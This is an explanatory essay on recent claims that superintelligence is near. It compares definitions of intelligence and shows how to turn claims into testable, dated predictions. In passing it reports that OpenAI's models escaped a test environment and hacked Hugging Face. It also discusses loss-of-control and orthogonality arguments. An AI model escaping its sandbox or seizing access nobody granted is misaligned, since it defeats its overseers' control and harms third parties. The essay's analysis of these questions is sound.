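# Claims that superintelligence is near and how to test them

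## What is being claimed and the terms needed to follow it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all intellectual tasks. Since 2024 the heads of the largest AI companies have given dates for its arrival, and some of them now speak of it in the present tense. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on X, "Superintelligence is arriving." Days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but some news reports still described it as unchecked when Wang posted.

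Wang based his argument on that proof, which he called the greatest intellectual achievement in human history, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He considered AI research much less demanding, so he reasoned that a model capable of the proof should soon be able to do that research and then take over the work of improving itself. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quoted him as saying that what still keeps models from surpassing people in every field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Wang gave no date for superintelligence. The "next year" in the post refers to the period when human choices will matter most, and a day later he added that the path is not inevitable.

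### The basic terms

Superintelligence (ASI) is a level above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. People set the threshold for each differently, and some use the two terms interchangeably. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places both on a continuum with no exact border, and puts ASI roughly where a system outperforms large groups of experts, not just individual ones.

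A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An internal model is one that a company has trained and uses itself but has not released. Companies often use frontier models internally well before the public can. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and within weeks it was briefing officials in Washington on a stronger model, Astra. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI credited Astra with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. So a chief executive who talks about what AI can do may have in mind a system that few people outside the company have used.

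A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. One example is the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. ETV Bharat's account of Wang's post starts in December 2024, less than two years before the Riemann proof, when OpenAI's o3 model solved some of the AIME's hardest questions.

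Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build the next. This work is part of AI R&D, the research and engineering that companies do to make new models. Axios reported that, as of August 2026, nobody had fully automated the loop, since people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

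Several of the claims also use "the singularity", a looser term. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el avance de la IA* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as a hypothetical moment when machines far surpass human intellect and technical progress becomes hard to predict. Other people use it to mean only that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which is a much weaker claim.

### The older idea

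The reasoning behind these claims dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published an article on the "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be slow or stop. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI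 around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished: a mind like a human one but faster, a collective that works like a large group of people, and a mind that can do things people cannot do at all.

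### The claims in order of date

OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, according to Glenn Lockwood's list of dated predictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a vaguer timeframe on his personal site in September 2024: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* quoted more of the sentence, in which Altman allowed that it might take longer.

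Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead writes of "powerful AI", and he defines his term more fully than the other speakers do. He gave the definition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it in 2026. Powerful AI, as he defines it, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. It runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote in the 2024 essay that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2025, in a passage that Lockwood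 quotes, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

By June 2025, claims about superintelligence had begun to shift from the future tense to the present. In an essay that month, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected systems that could figure out novel insights to arrive in 2026 and said robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He called using AI tools to build better AI a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but acknowledged that this differs from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He described the change as gradual, with one wonder after another becoming routine.

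Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in a letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". His reason was that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly for now. He didn't name a year, but said "the rest of this decade" would probably decide the path the technology takes. *The Future is for Everyone*, a second Meta essay from August 2026, describes people using superintelligence "in the next few years".

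Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and competes with OpenAI, made two predictions at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and no later than the next. He also said AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. In September he told *The Economist* that AI could pass the sum of human intelligence in about five years, according to Infobae.

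Amodei's second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out the same month as the Davos talk. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". He saw a "decent chance" of it arriving in one to two years and a "very strong chance" of it arriving in the next few. His first reason was that AI systems have improved smoothly for a decade as companies added computing power and training tasks. If that continues, he argued, AI must overtake people at essentially everything within a few years. His second reason was the loop in which AI helps build better AI. AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, and he thought a generation of AI able to build the next one autonomously might be only one to two years off. In a note, he explained that his dates were for the technology itself and that he expected many of its effects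 on society to take a few years longer.

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Musk wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. He said OpenAI's models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. In August Altman predicted a lesser milestone, saying OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

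Alex Turner, now outside the AI companies, worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years and announced his resignation in July 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon. At a conference in New Delhi in October, he said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's paraphrase. He called AI abilities "spiky", saying that in mathematics the systems are already superintelligent in many ways, but that they can still fall short in common sense. In NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, from the same event, Turner said that his expectations matched those of Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who had recently lowered his estimate for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3. That is hard to reconcile with Turner's date for superintelligence, because AGI is supposed to come first.

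Counting from the day of the statement converts some of these horizons into calendar dates. In the table, "a few thousand days" means 2,000 to 4,000 days, although the phrase has no exact value.

| Speaker and date | What is to come | When |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | March 2030 to September 2035, or later |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 to 2027 |
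| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than all humans together | 2030 or 2031 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly January 2027 to January 2028, possibly much later |
| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system that Altman would call AGI | End of 2026 |
| Turner, October 2026 | Superintelligence | October 2027 to April 2028 |

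### What depends on the claims

Legislators have started to act on these claims. After Wang's post, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She already supported the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, according to Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Such a ban needs a definition that a court can apply. It also needs an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive, because a bill that takes two years to pass is of little use if superintelligence is one year away. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, had warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that if AI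 sets off an explosion of the kind Good described, the resulting problems will come faster than human institutions can handle by slow trial and error.

Investors are betting on the same expectations. Amodei wrote in a note to his January essay that AI's actual productivity did not yet account for much of American economic growth, but that spending on data centres by a market that expects AI-driven growth later did contribute. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that pursues self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the speakers in the table run companies that need such money, which is a good reason to check their claims but not evidence that the claims are false. They also warn publicly of the dangers. NDTV reported that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing gave 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including one that AI could pose an existential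 threat to humanity.

The companies' safety decisions also depend on the timetable. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of frontier models, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. President Trump dismissed the need for a slowdown, arguing that American companies would lose to China. Musk has proposed giving rival companies about a week to test any much more powerful model before its release. Zuckerberg wants all the companies, including Meta, to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement, and he regards wide distribution of superintelligence as the real safeguard. A week of testing may be reasonable for a somewhat better chatbot but reckless for a country of geniuses.

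To test one of these claims, a reader has to settle what the speaker means by intelligence, restate the claim as a prediction with a date and a result that would show it was wrong, and look at how earlier predictions fared. The reader then needs evidence on what today's systems can and cannot do, how long a task they will be able to complete if the trend continues, how test results compare with real work, whether AI can do AI research, and whether progress is speeding up. It also helps to know what the claim implies about the next model, since that model will provide the first chance to check it.

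## Working out what "intelligence" means in a claim

Two people can agree about everything an AI system has done and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they mean different things by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses six published positions to judge the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the definition based on task performance. It failed under three others, including one that uses a set of human psychological tests and one that measures how efficiently a system learns. It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no answers. One person chose the definitions and did all the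 scoring, and the evidence is now old, so the individual verdicts carry little weight. The differences between the verdicts matter more, because they come from measuring different things, and more evidence about the systems would not remove them.

Most speakers mean one of four things by intelligence. They seldom announce which, but their wording and their evidence usually give it away.

| Sense | Wording that suggests it | Evidence that would support it |
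|---|---|---|
| Performance across tasks | "Better than people at", "can do" | Results on many kinds of task, against a named group of people |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | "Learns", "adapts", "figures out" | How little practice a system needs on tasks unlike its training |
| Effectiveness at reaching goals | "Achieves", "pursues", "plans" | Success in many unfamiliar situations |
| Power over the world | "Takes over", "transforms", "controls" | What a system can reach and change, and who can stop it |

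The evidence for a claim and the conclusion drawn from it often involve different senses of "intelligence". Wang's evidence in November was a mathematical proof, which is performance on one task, while the congresswoman who responded by calling for a ban was worried about power. When the senses differ, readers should look for an argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions by two further questions. The first is whether the system can already do the tasks or only learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. Musk's phrase "smarter than any human" leaves both questions open.

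### Performance across tasks

Most companies define AGI by performance. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three of these definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, Google DeepMind as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as the point at which AI matches people at all tasks. None of the companies specifies which people it means. The comparison could be with the best person at each task, a random person, an average, or a large group, and a system might pass one of these tests long before another. Aguilera Briones notes that the definitions also leave open which tasks count and how much access and effort each side gets.

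Money can depend on how a company defines AGI. Fletcher and Khan discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure by selling an existing product to more customers, without making the product more capable.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a finer scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. It has five levels of performance. Emerging means about as good as an unskilled person, Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, Expert means the top 10 percent, Virtuoso means the top 1 percent, and Superhuman means better than everyone. A chess program can be Superhuman as a narrow system without counting as a general one at all. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging AGI,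 and considered Competent AGI the closest match to what most people had meant by "AGI". Anyone using the scale has to say both how good and how broad a system is. Fletcher and Khan note that it doesn't settle which tasks should count or how to sample them.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom also defines superintelligence by performance, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes this definition and Bostrom's remark that it leaves open how the intellect works and whether it has conscious experience. The definition can therefore cover a computer program, an enhanced brain or an organization. But it doesn't specify how large a margin counts as "greatly" or how many people the intellect has to outperform.

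*From AGI to ASI*, the 2026 report by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the most concrete threshold. It compares ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. ASI would reliably outperform such a group on virtually all tasks of human interest, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Even the smallest such group, 10,000 experts, would put in 100,000 person-years of work, and the system would have to do better in about a year.

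Fixing the human benchmark's technology at 2010 keeps the benchmark from rising as people's tools improve. Without a fixed date, the experts could even build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and by that standard no machine could ever be ahead of people. The DeepMind paper also considers calling a system superintelligent once a large group of people could add nothing to its performance. It rejects this "human obsolescence" definition, partly because the definition might set the bar much higher and partly because it could be taken to mean that people would have no role, when they would still have to decide which results are worth having.

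The top level of Morris and colleagues' scale requires a system to outperform every individual, while DeepMind's ASI has to outperform an organization the size of a research field. If Musk's prediction of AI "smarter than any human" came true on time and the AI was that good in every area, it would reach the top of the Morris scale but could still fall far short of DeepMind's threshold. His separate prediction of AI smarter than all of humanity is closer to what DeepMind describes. So is Amodei's "country of geniuses", because *From AGI to ASI* allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

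Nobody can run DeepMind's comparison, because it would require 10,000 experts to work for ten years with computers from 2010. The closest substitute is to test AI on a problem that a whole field had worked on for decades before capable AI existed. Such problems are common in mathematics but much rarer in work like running a school, so this substitute tests some abilities better than others.

A common complaint about all these definitions is that they draw no sharp line, so a speaker can always declare success or postpone it. The DeepMind paper replies that intelligence is a continuum and doesn't need one. As long as ASI is much further along the continuum than AGI, people can sensibly discuss how one might lead to the other. The paper accepts that some systems will fall in between, such as one that performs at expert level in every area but no higher. This is a good answer for researchers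 who study how AI might develop. It is less useful to a legislator drafting a ban or two people settling a bet, who need a line somewhere even if its exact place is arbitrary.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience, and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are the knowledge built into the system from the start, experience is the practice or data it has had since, and generalization difficulty is how far the new tasks differ from anything it has met before. Chollet rejected performance as a measure of intelligence. Under his definition, intelligence produces skill, but a system with very little intelligence can still become highly skilled through a great deal of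 practice.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after two million. By Chollet's definition, the quick learner is much more intelligent, unless its designers had already built in most of what there is to know about card games. As Fletcher and Khan explain, he objects to ordinary tests because a developer can raise a system's score by using large amounts of data or by tuning the system to one task. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to make this harder. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, a difference that scores alone would not show.

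Efficiency can also refer to computing power, which is more open to dispute. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), argued that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They did value learning quickly from limited data, so they agree with Chollet about practice but not about computing power. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) favors Chollet's definition but doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, and treats it as one sign among others.

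A claim about superintelligence can be true in one of these two senses and false in the other. A model trained on vastly more examples than any student will ever see may perform at a superhuman level but learn inefficiently. That inefficiency doesn't matter to the user if the task is fixed, such as checking a proof, but it matters a great deal for work that keeps changing, where nobody has collected the examples yet.

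Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, take the emphasis on learning further and object to using people as the yardstick. They argue that evolution shaped human intelligence for survival in the physical world, and that people mistake it for general intelligence because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He is good compared with other people, but an ordinary computer plays much better, using a program that is no longer especially hard to write. So they consider it circular to define general intelligence as whatever people have and then cite people as proof that it exists.

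They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also do tasks that people can't do at all. The natural measure would be how fast a system adapts to a new task. Such an AI could be made up of specialized systems, because a system that focuses on a narrow problem can usually handle it better than one that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks.

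Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that with realistic amounts of both a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it weakens the case for the word "general" more than it weakens claims about superintelligence. Bostrom and the DeepMind researchers compare AI with people on tasks that people care about, which works whether or not human ability extends beyond those tasks. The alternative is also vague, since someone has to decide which tasks are "important", and "exceed people" still measures AI against humans.

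### Effectiveness at reaching goals

Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one, which is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. In their mathematical version of this definition, an agent is anything that takes actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example from *Universal Intelligence*, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins both coins if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

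The agent's score is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, including whatever it rewards, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
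- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A long random string has no such shortcut.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
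- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An invented example with three environments shows how the sum behaves. Its complexities are much smaller than real ones would be.

| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Reward of a chess specialist | Reward of a simple all-round learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Small maze | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
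| Chess | 12 | 0.0002 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The specialist scores about 0.014 in total and the all-round learner about 0.081, nearly six times as much, although the learner can't play chess. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat then world champion Garry Kasparov, below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue would be useless if someone changed the rules of chess, while Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

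The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average when simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter deliberately weighted environments by complexity rather than difficulty. A very complex environment can be easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K for an environment requires finding the shortest program that describes it, which means running every shorter program to see what it produces. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. A shorter program that is still running might eventually produce the right answer, so there is no general way to confirm that the shortest one has been found. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes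 the difficulty to this obstacle, known as the halting problem. It also rules out building AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. Legg and Joel Veness concluded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the original formula is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and developed a prototype test that replaces the infinite sum with a sample of randomly generated programs.

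Critics have focused on the weights. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in environments at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) similarly argues that the formula favours the simplest problems and contains no real measure of difficulty. In the table above, the specialist's perfect chess adds less than 2 percent to its total. This weighting fits poorly with the idea of superintelligence as the ability to solve problems too hard for people.

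A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For complexity alone this hardly matters, because switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But those bits multiply or divide the weights, which can change which agent scores higher. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, and the language describes this environment so briefly that it gets 99.9 percent of the weight. An agent that happens to make the right first move then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. The paper uses similar constructions to prove that some language gives an agent that does nothing a score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and that another gives AIXI a score near zero. This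 is the strongest case against treating the measure's scores as objective, and Hutter himself invented AIXI and helped devise the measure.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple, natural languages to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages they rigged are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory account of what makes a language natural. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That is true, but an agent doesn't need to do so to score highly, because most of the available score can be earned in the simple environments.

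*From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind paper whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, uses the formula to support the claim that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the far end. It doesn't use the formula to score real systems, and it acknowledges the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in this one. The measure gives a precise idea of what "more intelligent" could mean, but nobody can use it to determine how intelligent a given model is, so it can't support a predicted date for superintelligence.

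### Arguments that change the meaning halfway

Some arguments about superintelligence start with one sense of "intelligence" and finish with another. Müller and Cannon found this in the standard argument that AI could end humanity, which they reduce to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant system might have no goal except making paperclips. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human existence.

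They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the premise about control, they take it to mean general intelligence, which is everything the human mind does, only more of it. In the premise about goals, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal that someone else has set. In their view, the argument also fails if the word means general intelligence throughout, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds, and something far above human level should be able to do the same. It fails too if the word means instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games far better than any person, is skilled at reaching its goal but has no information about anything beyond the board, and it isn't clear to them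 how such a system would become a danger. They do allow that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could cause great damage.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent AI could think about its goals, since it could think about anything people can. But it could judge a new goal only by the goal it already holds. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would normally keep its goal. He allows exceptions where adopting a new goal serves the old one, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changes its goal.

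The disagreement depends on whether there are moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and then act on, and Häggström leaves some of that question open. His reply convincingly answers the charge that the argument is invalid, because it uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. It doesn't show that any particular AI system can reach goals across a wide enough range of situations to be dangerous, and AlphaZero lacks that range. A theorem or a game record shows skill inside a fixed set of rules, so anyone who argues from such evidence to loss of control has to explain how the skill extends to situations without such rules.

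### Power over the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that debates about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than people were 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains. The difference comes from knowledge, tools and institutions, and AI could add to human power in the same way. They don't accept that a more capable model is automatically more powerful, because power also depends on what people let the model do and how others respond. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that this view moves the work of safety from the model to institutions, incentives and rules.

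Even DeepMind's imagined ASI would have limited power. *From AGI to ASI* points out that some experiments on living things or economies have to run in real time, that building things takes materials and energy, and that intelligence can't make up for missing information. A system might design a thousand promising drugs in a day, but the trials might still take years.

There is also evidence for the opposing view. Capable models sometimes gain access that nobody granted them, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could still shut the models down, so the incident shows that they gained power but not that OpenAI lost control of them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology, because something unprecedented can also spread slowly. That is a fair criticism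 of their label, but their distinction still holds, because even someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful needs to explain how, and test scores alone don't explain it. Amodei's definition partly explains it by listing what powerful AI would have access to.

### Two meanings of the singularity

"The singularity" needs the same care. Kurzweil uses the term in its usual sense, for a moment that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes as an unmistakable break. In Altman's version, the change begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so each new AI capability may count as another sign that the singularity has begun.

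The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it describes growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. If AI ability doubled in one year, again in the next six months, again in the next three, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within two years. Exponential growth, with one doubling every year, never reaches infinity in a finite time. According to *From AGI to ASI*, people now use "singularity" for any very rapid takeoff, including steady exponential growth, and in nature, growth toward a singularity usually slows long before reaching one.

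Kurzweil's version can be tested. If 2045 comes and AI hasn't clearly overtaken people, or if experts can still forecast technical progress reasonably well, then he was wrong. Altman's version is much harder to test, because he expects both ordinary days and impressive new models. Only a long stall in progress would count against it, and he hasn't said how long. He could still be right, since large changes can be gradual, and industrialization had no single starting day either. But his statement that the singularity has begun gives a listener almost nothing to check. The dated predictions in *The Gentle Singularity*, about novel insights and robots, are more useful for judging him.

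### One system judged in each sense

Imagine a system that proves theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for a century, but fails at some tasks most adults find easy, such as keeping track of a family's appointments for a month. Suppose someone tests it on 100 kinds of intellectual task. It beats every person on 40, does at least as well as a typical skilled adult on another 45, and does worse on the other 15.

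On the scale of Morris and colleagues, the system is Superhuman at the narrow skill of mathematics. As a general system it is Competent, because it reaches the median on most kinds of task (85 of 100) but the Superhuman level on only 40. Those 40 also fall far short of the "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition. Its theorems might meet DeepMind's threshold as individual problems, since a whole field had worked on them for much longer than ten years, but ASI has to meet that threshold in almost every domain. A headline writer who knows only about the theorems and a user who knows only about the appointments could both describe the system accurately and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

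Chollet would want to know how the system came to prove the theorems. The proofs alone don't show whether it learned new mathematics from a few examples or trained on millions of similar proofs. A better test would be to show it ten worked examples of each of the 15 tasks it failed, chosen so that nothing similar was in its training, and then have it try again. If it now succeeds at 12 of the 15, it had mostly lacked practice, and it also looks strong by Goldfeder and colleagues' standard of adaptable intelligence. If it still fails all 15, it has trouble learning, even if it goes on to prove more theorems.

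Under the Legg-Hutter measure, the system might gain more for its mathematics than it loses for the missed appointments, even though simple environments carry the most weight. "Simple" here means that a short program can describe the environment. A household would take a long program, because it contains people, habits, moods and a calendar full of exceptions. A formal proof is closer to a game with a few rules, so a much shorter program can describe it. Most of the score would depend on how the system handles a huge number of small, abstract environments that nobody has tested.

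The 100 results don't show how much power the system has. A system that proves theorems on an isolated computer controls nothing. If it had a company's passwords, a budget and permission to act unsupervised, it could do a lot of good or harm, and the 15 weak spots might make the harm more likely. Anyone who calls it superintelligent in this sense has to say what it is connected to, what it can do without asking, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

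## Turning a claim into a dated prediction and checking past ones

Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 has a date, but only Altman can say whether it came true. A prediction that other people can check needs an event, a date, a probability, a resolution criterion and a judge other than the speaker. The resolution criterion is the observation, agreed in advance, that settles whether the event happened. The probability matters because a speaker who says only that something "could" happen can never be wrong. If someone puts 60 percent on each of many forecasts, listeners can check whether about six in ten come true.

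Few public claims about superintelligence have all five parts, so the reader has to supply the missing ones. Each choice can make the claim easier or harder to satisfy than the speaker meant, which is a reason to write the choices down before looking at the evidence.

### Ability, use and effect

An event such as the arrival of AGI can also be dated at different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, distinguishes three. Capability existence comes when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when companies build that ability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics on a large scale.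 A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The gaps between stages can be long. After American factories began adopting electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the whole sector. But Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming such delays will recur, because ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months and a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

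Outsiders can see products and productivity statistics for themselves, but a capability that exists only in an internal model is much harder to check, because the company sees it first and decides what to publish. Most of the dates company heads have given are for capability, and Amodei says explicitly that he means capability.

### A vague claim and a precise one

Wang's post of 22 November is hard to test as written. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as writing that the gaps that keep models from greatly surpassing people in every field are "no longer intelligence". He thought it likely that AI would become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, "vastly outperforming the best humans". The post gives an event and a rough probability, but no date, criterion or judge. A defender could also excuse any failure, such as a badly planned clinical trial,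 by saying that the model lacked know-how rather than intelligence. A testable version has to count the result regardless of the reason for it.

| Part | Wang's post | One testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Models greatly surpass people in every field | One system beats leading specialists in at least 18 of 20 named fields |
| Date | None | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | "Likely" | 70 percent |
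| Resolution criterion | None | In each field, reviewers prefer the system's work on at least 8 of 10 new problems, without knowing who did it |
| Judge | None | A panel that Meta neither employs nor pays |

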